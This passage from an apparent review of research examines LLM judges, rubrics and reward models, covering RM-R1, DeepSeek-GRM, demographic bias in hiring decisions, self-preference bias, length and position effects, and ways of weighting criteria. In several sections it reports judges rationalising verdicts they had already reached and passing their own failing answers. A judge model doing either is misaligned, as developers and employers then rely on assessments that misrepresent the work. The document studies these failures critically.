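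Kocielnik and colleagues suspect that a self-report makes traits and values more prominent, and that the model's next responses reflect them. But they did not include a control condition with 44 questions on an unrelated topic, such as geography, so any questionnaire might have had the same effect.

The questionnaires about policies offer a little support for conditioning. Kocielnik and colleagues looked at pairs of runs that differed only in which policy the questionnaire described. In the card game, pairs with a larger difference in stated intention also had a larger difference in cards turned over (a correlation of 0.46), so the strength of the stated intention seems to have affected behavior. A setting that made the model more responsive to wording in general could produce the same pattern. For deference the correlation was −0.02, which suggests that the models followed the policy under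 discussion regardless of how firmly they had endorsed it.

Moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation lowered the correlation between stated intentions and deference from 0.47 to −0.07, so the match within one conversation was not evidence of self-insight.

### Rubrics that models write for themselves

A model could also fail to follow its criteria because it applies them erratically. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, write rubrics for judging chat replies, dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The models received a description of the task, sometimes with examples, and typically produced five to eight criteria with definitions and scales. They then scored texts on one criterion at a time, with the criteria in the prompt. The models gave no overall verdict, so the study can't show how much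 each criterion would have counted toward one.

To test consistency, the researchers had each model score the texts twice, once with the rubric alone and once with some scored examples added. They did the same with rubrics that people had written for each dataset. Averaged over the five models, the two rounds of scoring agreed this often:

| Texts | Model's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|
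| Chat replies | 75% | 78% |
| Dialogue | 76% | 85% |
| News summaries | 63% | 60% |
| Biomedical summaries | 64% | 60% |

Overall, agreement averaged 69 percent with the models' own rubrics and 71 percent with human ones, which doesn't support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models interpret their own rubrics more effectively. Agreement can also be misleading. When GPT-4o scored biomedical summaries twice with its own rubric, the two rounds agreed on 92 percent of scores but correlated at only 0.53. This can happen when a judge gives most texts the same mark.

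The researchers also had judge models apply rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama. On dialogue, the judges mostly agreed. With Llama's rubric, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all judges give identical scores, was between 0.73 and 0.81 for every criterion. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion in either rubric, including accuracy and relevance. Judges evidently score the same summary differently on a criterion such as accuracy, so they could reach different verdicts even if they gave each criterion the same weight.

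### Judges trained to write criteria

Some developers now routinely train judges to state their criteria. Many of these judges are reward models, which score another model's answers during its training, so the model being trained can learn the judge's mistaken preferences. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes explicit criteria as a recent trend in reward model design. It warns that a rubric that omits something important can produce a misleading score even when the commentary reads well.

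Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a judge that works almost exactly like the imaginary hiring model. Given an ordinary chat question and two answers, it writes a rubric, gives each item a percentage weight, justifies the weights, compares the answers and names a winner. The criteria are in the context when the judge gives its verdict, but it writes them after seeing both answers, so it can choose criteria that favour the answer it prefers.

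The researchers built up the method one step at a time, starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and measured how often each version chose the better answer on a benchmark called RewardBench:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 85.8% |
| Trained by rewarding correct verdicts | 89.5% |
| Same, with rubrics | 90.1% |
| Same, with questions sorted into chat and reasoning | 90.8% |
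| Full method, which first imitates worked examples | 91.4% |

The rubrics contributed 0.6 points of the total 5.6-point gain. Sorting the questions helped mainly on reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 94.2 to 96.3 percent. For those problems, the final prompt has the judge work out its own solution instead of writing a rubric.

The training gives the judge little reason to follow its rubric. The judge's reward is 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the rubric. Stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the worked examples to justify choosing the answer already labelled as better. Their rubrics therefore fit the rationalisation account, in which criteria are written to support a known verdict. The examples might still teach the judge which criteria tend to separate good answers from bad ones, but they don't teach it to decide by those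 criteria.

Chen and colleagues say that RM-R1 follows its rubrics faithfully, and illustrate this with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge weighted accuracy at 40 percent, comprehensiveness at 30, clarity at 20 and helpfulness at 10. It then rejected one answer partly because it listed vision loss, which the judge classed as atypical. One example can't establish what weights the judge actually used. Sickle-cell disease can also damage the retina and cause vision loss, so the example shows another weakness of rubrics, which is that weighting accuracy heavily doesn't help when the judge is wrong about which answer is accurate.

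### Taking the criteria away

DeepSeek's judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes "principles" before it criticises the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. Like RM-R1, it writes them after seeing the answers. Before training it, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tried the idea on two models without special training. They compared verdicts made with no principles, with the model's own principles, and with a filtered set. The filtered principles came from GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those that had led it to the correct verdict:

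| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, hard chat questions | GPT-4o, following instructions | Gemma-2-27B, hard chat questions | Gemma-2-27B, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principles | 76.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Own principles | 75.9 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Filtered principles | 77.8 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

A model's own principles made almost no difference in three of the four comparisons. Filtered principles helped in all four, which suggests that the content of a list can affect verdicts. For Gemma, the filtered list came from a different model. But the filter used the correct answers to the test questions. If it kept "prefer the shorter answer" because the shorter answer happened to be right, the principle worked as a hint about that question and is little help in judging the next one.

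After training, the principles appeared to matter more. DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9 percent across the benchmarks with them and 67.5 without. When it made eight attempts at each question and added up the scores, the figures were 70.6 and 68.0. The drop of about two and a half points suggests that writing principles helped, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of their content from the effect of the extra text. A judge trained to write principles may also do worse without them because the task differs from its training.

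Liu and colleagues also found that when they put the correct answer in the prompt to produce training examples, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. A model that already has the verdict is apparently less likely to work through the criteria, which is a reason to be cautious about RM-R1's worked examples too.

A third judge, EvalPlanner, writes a plan for evaluating responses to a particular instruction, then follows it to reach a verdict. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes training the judge on examples of plans and reasoning that led to correct and incorrect verdicts, and reports that plans with no set format worked better than plans in a fixed one. This favours letting a judge choose what to write. But the comparison is between two kinds of plan, and the researchers again chose between plans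 by the verdicts they produced.

### Why higher accuracy does not show reweighting

None of these tests of trained judges estimated weights, and a gain in accuracy can come from better weights (a higher $G$ in the lens model equation) or from greater consistency (a higher $R_s$). If the cues predict the true answers with a correlation $R_e$ of 0.90, the judgments of a judge with a $G$ of 0.80 and an $R_s$ of 0.75 correlate 0.54 with the true answers, ignoring the equation's small last term. Raising either $G$ to 0.90 or $R_s$ to 0.85 would increase this correlation to 0.61. The judge could also become more accurate by reading more carefully and catching factual errors it had missed.

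It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and infer from stable accuracy that a judge's weights did not change. On many benchmark questions, the better answer is better in most respects. If it is both more accurate and better written, a judge will choose it whether accuracy counts for 90 percent of the decision or 10 percent. A list of criteria could reverse the judge's priorities without changing its accuracy on such questions. The small effect of RM-R1's rubrics on accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they did not change the weights.

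RM-R1 would be unusually easy to test by editing its list of criteria before the verdict, because it states its weights as percentages. A researcher could swap the weights for accuracy (40 percent) and helpfulness (10 percent) and see whether the weights fitted to its verdicts changed to match. The test would need many comparisons in which accuracy and helpfulness favor different answers, which a benchmark with obvious winners doesn't provide.

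### Thinking about bias before deciding

An older experiment did measure how much weight a model gave to cues, but only irrelevant ones. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0 to make yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 situations, such as job offers, loans and visas. They varied the person's age, race and gender in every combination, for a total of 9,450 questions, and regressed the log odds of a yes on those three attributes. Without any intervention, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60.

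In some versions of the prompt, the model had to think out loud about how to avoid bias before it decided. It did this after reading the profile, unlike the people in the hiring experiments who committed to criteria before they learned an applicant's gender. Its statement remained in the context when it decided. A control version, which most later studies lack, asked for an unbiased decision without thinking out loud.

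Thinking about bias first reduced discrimination, but it was not necessary. Two short additions to the prompt were among the most effective interventions, and neither asked the model to write anything before deciding. One told the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal, and the other told it to decide as if it had never seen them. Each reduced the average effect of the demographic attributes to about 0.15 in log odds, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of approval to 54 percent. The decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model probably still weighed the rest of each profile much as before. Tamkin and colleagues did not test this directly by estimating weights for qualifications.

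Claude 2.0 is obsolete, but similar demographic effects have persisted. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined hiring decisions by 29 models across 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions and human preferences selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than non-disabled ones. In experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 percent fewer.

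Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after that training and found that it increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent and the penalty for disability by 152 percent. Those figures overstate the change in priorities, because the training also increased the weights on qualifications by 235 to 352 percent. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by roughly 10 to 50 percent, and the penalty for disability shrank by roughly 25 to 45 percent.

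The study didn't ask models for criteria, but its results suggest which biases a list of criteria would have to correct. A model told to think about bias might guard against disadvantaging women when it actually tends to favour them. One of Tamkin and colleagues' prompts addressed this by warning the model against favouring historically disadvantaged groups. The models also gave women and Black candidates more credit than others for the same work experience, so a single stated weight, such as "work experience: 30 percent", could not be accurate for every applicant.

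## Judging criterion by criterion and combining the scores

A judge that reads or writes a list of criteria still weighs the evidence itself, and may weigh it the same way as before. An employer can take the weighing away from a hiring model by asking it only to score each criterion, not to say which applicant it prefers. For each criterion, the model first copies out the relevant passages of the application, then scores the criterion from those passages alone. A short program then does fixed-formula combination, multiplying each score by a weight the employer set in advance and adding the results.

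The employer then controls how much each score counts in the verdict, but the model still decides what goes into each score.

### What a formula can fix

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $q_k$ be the score that an applicant deserves on it. Suppose an irrelevant cue, such as the applicant's name, raises that score by $h_k$ points. The total is then

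$$T = \sum_k w_k (q_k + h_k) = \sum_k w_k q_k + \sum_k w_k h_k$$

The last calculation is how much the name affects the verdict. Suppose the model scores skills and polish out of ten, with weights of 75 and 25 percent. If the name adds one point to polish only, the total rises by 0.25, and the employer could reduce this effect by giving polish less weight. If the name adds a point to both scores, the total rises by a full point whatever the weights are. Psychologists call this spread of one impression across separate ratings a halo effect.

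The weights in the formula can also differ from the revealed weights. If the model gives nearly every applicant 7 or 8 for skills but anything from 2 to 10 for polish, the skills score can move those applicants' totals by at most 0.75 points, while polish can move them by 2. Polish will then decide most comparisons, despite its weight of 25 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), whose *Autorubric* software framework makes a separate model call for each criterion, warn that models scoring on a numerical scale can cluster their scores on a single number. An employer who uses a formula should still regress the verdicts on the cues.

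### Formulas that beat the people they copy

The main reason to expect a formula to help comes from research on human judges. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) analysed the judgments of 29 clinicians who had used personality-test profiles to decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgments, then used the sum to classify the patients in the clinician's place. On average, the clinicians' judgments correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the weighted sums correlated 0.31.

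The sums used the clinicians' own weights, so their greater accuracy came only from applying those weights the same way every time. Karelaia and Hogarth found the same gain from consistency across many other tasks.

A language model may have less inconsistency to remove. Gemini's scores for freelancers, for example, hardly varied between repeated runs, although GPT-4.1's comparisons of answers were less stable. Goldberg's formulas also received the test results as numbers, whereas an LLM judge usually has to produce them by reading a text, and irrelevant cues can influence it while it reads.

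### Locking the evidence before scoring

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In the simplest, the judge gave a direct verdict and a short explanation. In another, the prompt named accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria. In the strictest, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations and could not change the notes afterwards. It then scored each criterion from the notes alone and added up the scores with equal weights.

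For most of the experiments, a single model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have had much of an advantage. The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text. They measured how far the verdicts moved toward the padded summary, both in percentage points and as a share of all movement (toward the padded summary, toward the other one, or into ties). The ranges cover five judges:

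| Procedure | Share of movement toward padded text | Shift toward padded text | "Tie" on unlabelled pairs without padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 points | 0% |
| Named criteria | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 points | 71–84% |
| Evidence locked first | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 points | 82–94% |

Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone produced almost the same figures. Locking the evidence nearly eliminated the effect of padding, but naming criteria alone seems to have increased it, perhaps because a padded summary looks more complete.

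The shares exaggerate the harm from naming criteria, though. In percentage points, the ranges for named criteria and direct verdicts overlap. The direct judges also never answered "Tie" on the unpadded summaries. If they started with no ties here too, any movement that did not go to the padded summary must have gone into ties, so their lower share doesn't mean that padding pushed verdicts toward the shorter summary.

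A share can also be high when very few verdicts have moved. In a related test, Tapwal and colleagues labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. With the evidence locked, the label's share of the movement was 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B, because 10 verdicts in 1,000 moved toward the label and 3 moved away. The same label moved direct verdicts by 29 to 51 percentage points, and verdicts with named criteria by 55 to 71. This test is the stronger evidence that locking helps, because with locked evidence no judge's verdicts moved more than one percentage point toward the label.

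Some of this stability arises because the judges that locked their evidence answered "Tie" nearly every time. If a judge always answered "Tie", padding and labels could never change its verdict. Those answers were probably right, because two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But we can't tell from pairs this similar whether a judge using the strict procedure would still choose the better summary when one was clearly better.

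The middle procedure was also weaker than described. Tapwal and colleagues say the judge reasons through each criterion before the verdict, but the prompt they print lists the criteria and then asks for the verdict before the explanation. A judge following it reads the criteria but writes nothing about them before deciding. The comparison is therefore between naming criteria and a much longer routine of quoting, scoring and adding, and it doesn't show which part of the routine helped. None of the arms included irrelevant text of the same length to control for the routine's length.

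All five judges were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It covers only summaries.

### Favouring one's own work, one criterion at a time

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested larger judges on an irrelevant cue that is harder to remove, which is whether the judge wrote the answer itself. Every criterion was a yes-or-no question, and for two of the benchmarks a program could check the right answer, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

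$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the judge treats its own failures the same as other models' failures. On code, eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it judged 97 percent of all the tests correctly, so the ratio compares two small error rates. When the researchers grouped problems by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two reliably so.

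Favouritism may not be the whole explanation. A model that misunderstands a programming problem while solving it will probably misunderstand it again while grading, and so pass its own incorrect code without recognising who wrote it. This would give an employer the wrong result, just as favouritism would. Grouping problems by difficulty does not rule out this explanation, because the misunderstanding may be specific to that model.

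The same study shows how such errors can still affect the total when a fixed formula combines the scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, each criterion has a weight that the judge never sees. GPT-5 still scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, after allowing for its general leniency, and the smallest Gemma model scored itself 10.9 points too high. The reference was a majority vote of five models, not a panel of doctors. Both Llama judges, however, wrongly passed their own failures less often than other models'.

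Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed much less self-preference when they applied yes-or-no criteria than when they compared two answers directly. Self-preference was slightly higher, though, when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all the criteria together. The researchers suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to excuse a failure. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

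*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result by removing writing style altogether. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a pool of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also scored them highly. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the researchers found that judges scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher.

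The bias returned when the prompt labeled the source of a selection. The average score was about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described the selection as the judge's own than when it named "another language model" as the source, regardless of the true source. The label raised all four criterion scores, by between 0.29 and 0.57 points, which is the halo effect from the formula above. Any weighted average of the four scores with positive weights would still rise by at least 0.29 points, so the only way to remove the bias is to hide the label from the judge.

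### Length, order and wording

Length bias does not always appear under a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams and graded all the answers, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's and earned almost the same share of full marks, 0.875 against 0.868. Longer answers to a question probably did better because they covered more of the rubric. Neither model favoured its own family's answers.

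This is weaker evidence than a padding experiment. A bonus for length could have hidden slightly worse answers from Sonnet, and no person graded the answers. But Lin also tested what made the grading reliable. Removing the criteria and their levels from the rubric while keeping the official answer barely changed agreement between judges (from 0.880 to 0.888, where 1 is perfect). Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by 7 percent of full marks. The criteria were nearly redundant when the judge had the official answer.

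That may partly explain why Pombal and colleagues found self-preference and Lin did not. A judge with an official answer has less need to rely on its own understanding of the question. Most judgments about job applicants have no official answer, so the exam results may not carry over to hiring.

A judge can miss padding even when length is one of its criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 artificial chatbot conversations on six criteria, including whether the reply was too short, too long or about right. The model recognised 70 percent of the replies labelled too brief but only 14 percent of those labelled too long. A formula for combining the scores could therefore give conciseness a large weight and still rarely penalise padding.

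The layout of the rubric is another irrelevant cue that can affect scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the options of a five-point scale so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 23 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last 25 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20 percent. Changing the order of the options changed which answer ranked first on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also affected the scores.

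Scoring each criterion in its own call avoids effects of criterion order but not of option order. Xu and colleagues recommend averaging over a few random orders. For judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave.

The wording of a criterion can predict the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from the text of the criterion alone whether a judge would pass an answer. The classifiers did better than chance. They would also do so with a perfect judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. An answer is more likely to fail "states the correct starting dose" than "is polite", and a classifier can learn this without seeing any answers.

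To separate difficulty from bias, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7 percent of pairs. When the researchers reversed the criterion's meaning and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 17 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32 percent for another's. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the altered texts, so some may not have been true opposites, even though the researchers checked them. The judge is also small and old. But if a judge gives the same verdict on opposite criteria, weighting that criterion mostly adds a constant to the total score.

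### Whether splitting a judgment makes it more accurate

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five methods of grading with a rubric, using tasks that experts had already graded, in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The simplest was to put the whole rubric into one prompt and ask for one score. The second was to have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, and the third was to tune the prompt automatically. The fourth, for answers with a checklist, was to make a separate call for each item and add up the results. The fifth, for more subjective tasks, was to have a model break the rubric into smaller criteria and use an optimisation procedure to find weights for them. The fifth method is the closest to combining scores by a fixed formula with learned weights.

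Averaging the published results over the five judge models gives these errors, as a percentage of the scoring scale:

| Method | School essays | Detecting harmful answers | Biology questions | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one prompt | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |
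| One call per checklist item | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Smaller criteria with learned weights | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |

The single prompt did best on three of the four tasks. Splitting the rubric into weighted criteria more than doubled the error on harmful answers. Answers that fully comply with a dangerous request and answers that refuse it belong at opposite ends of the scale, and adding up several partial scores probably pulled many of them toward the middle.

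This does not show that separate scoring is always worse. The optimiser learned its weights from 85 artificial examples, which Dev and colleagues suspect were unlike the real ones, so a formula with better weights might have done better. On the biology questions, where experts had listed exactly what each answer should contain, checking items separately helped the weaker judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3 to 15.5 percent, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0 to 14.4 percent, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. All five judges are older models that did not reason before answering, and the study measured their accuracy, not how much weight they gave any cue.

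When people grade with a detailed rubric, a formula can combine the criteria almost exactly as they do. Rao and Callison-Burch used chemistry exams in which teaching assistants had marked 27 criteria as met or not and given each answer a total score. They regressed the totals on the marks to recover the weights, which were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5 percent of the variance on three of the four questions. Deciding whether each criterion had been met was harder. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the graders on 78.0 percent of those decisions, and on 80.7 percent after seeing five graded examples.

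### Where the weights come from

Someone still has to choose the weights, but the choice may matter less than one would expect. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined formulas whose weights were not fitted to the outcome. On Goldberg's data, predictions using equal weights correlated 0.34 with the diagnoses, better than the clinicians or the formulas that imitated them, though the best possible weights reached 0.46. Random weights averaged 0.30 if each had the right sign. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it.

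Equal weights do well because good qualities tend to occur together. If skills and polish are uncorrelated and vary equally, a total that weights them 3 to 1 correlates 0.89 with one that weights them equally. If the two criteria correlate 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.96. The choice of weights then affects only the few cases where one applicant is better on skills and the other on polish, though an employer most needs help with those cases.

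*Not All Criteria Matter* tests weights for LLM judges in an unusually clean way. One model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and every method uses the same checks, so only the weights can make a difference. Asking GPT-4.1 to state numerical weights barely improved on equal ones. Weights calculated from its comparisons of two criteria at a time did better:

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Stated weights | Weights from comparisons |
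|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

The comparisons establish only which criterion is more important. The researchers choose a ratio, $\alpha$, to represent "more important", fill a table with $\alpha$, $1/\alpha$ or 1 for every pair, and find the weights whose ratios best fit the table (its principal eigenvector). Suppose the hiring model ranks skills above career fit and career fit above polish. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 49, 31 and 20 percent, and with $\alpha = 4$ they are 64, 26 and 10 percent. The researchers' choice of $\alpha$ therefore largely determines how much the weights differ once the model has ranked the criteria.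 They also chose $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, which may have slightly inflated the results.

As with people, asking models for numbers seems to be a poor way to find out what they consider important. But the benefit of better weights is only 1 to 4 percentage points, and another method in the same study achieved a good part of it just by giving less weight to overlapping criteria. Otherwise, three versions of "gives a clear recommendation" would count the same quality three times.

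Fitted weights are better than stated weights for reproducing an existing judge's decisions. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which university staff assigned salaries to profiles of colleagues, and 40 of them also stated their weights. For all 40, weights fitted to the salaries they had assigned earlier predicted the ones they assigned later better than their stated weights did. The salaries they assigned may not have been fair, though.

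An organisation can also use fitted weights to agree on a policy. The US agency that regulates trucking companies found that identical safety violations led to different fines in different regions. Its investigators each judged a set of cases, and researchers then showed them how much their fines differed and which differences in weights caused this. After several rounds of discussion and field tests, the investigators settled on a common formula, which the agency put on their laptops. They still had to assess matters such as culpability themselves, so an investigator's prejudice could affect the fine through that assessment, just as a model's prejudice can affect the result through its scores.

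### Leaving the overall verdict until last

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, proposed a procedure for company boards. The board agrees in advance on the assessments it needs, such as the quality of a takeover target's management. It makes each assessment separately, based on the facts, and nobody gives an overall opinion until all are complete. The members then review the assessments and decide using their judgment rather than a formula.

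The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, and only then gave an overall impression. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls that the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's previous interviews had. To his surprise, the overall impression predicted it about as well as the sum.

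Delaying the verdict keeps an early preference from influencing the separate scores, which is also the purpose of locking the evidence. Unlike a formula, it lets the judge use what the scores omit. For the hiring model, that could be a sound impression of career fit or a reaction to the applicant's name. A formula excludes both unless they have already affected the scores. The loss can be large, as it was when Cao and colleagues' reweighting replaced Kimi-K3's own verdicts on JudgeBench.

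An employer could have a program add up the locked scores, then ask the model for an overall verdict based on the same scores. If the two results disagree, either the list of criteria is missing something useful or the model has responded to something it should have ignored. Swapping the applicants' names and asking again would show whether the names caused the disagreement.
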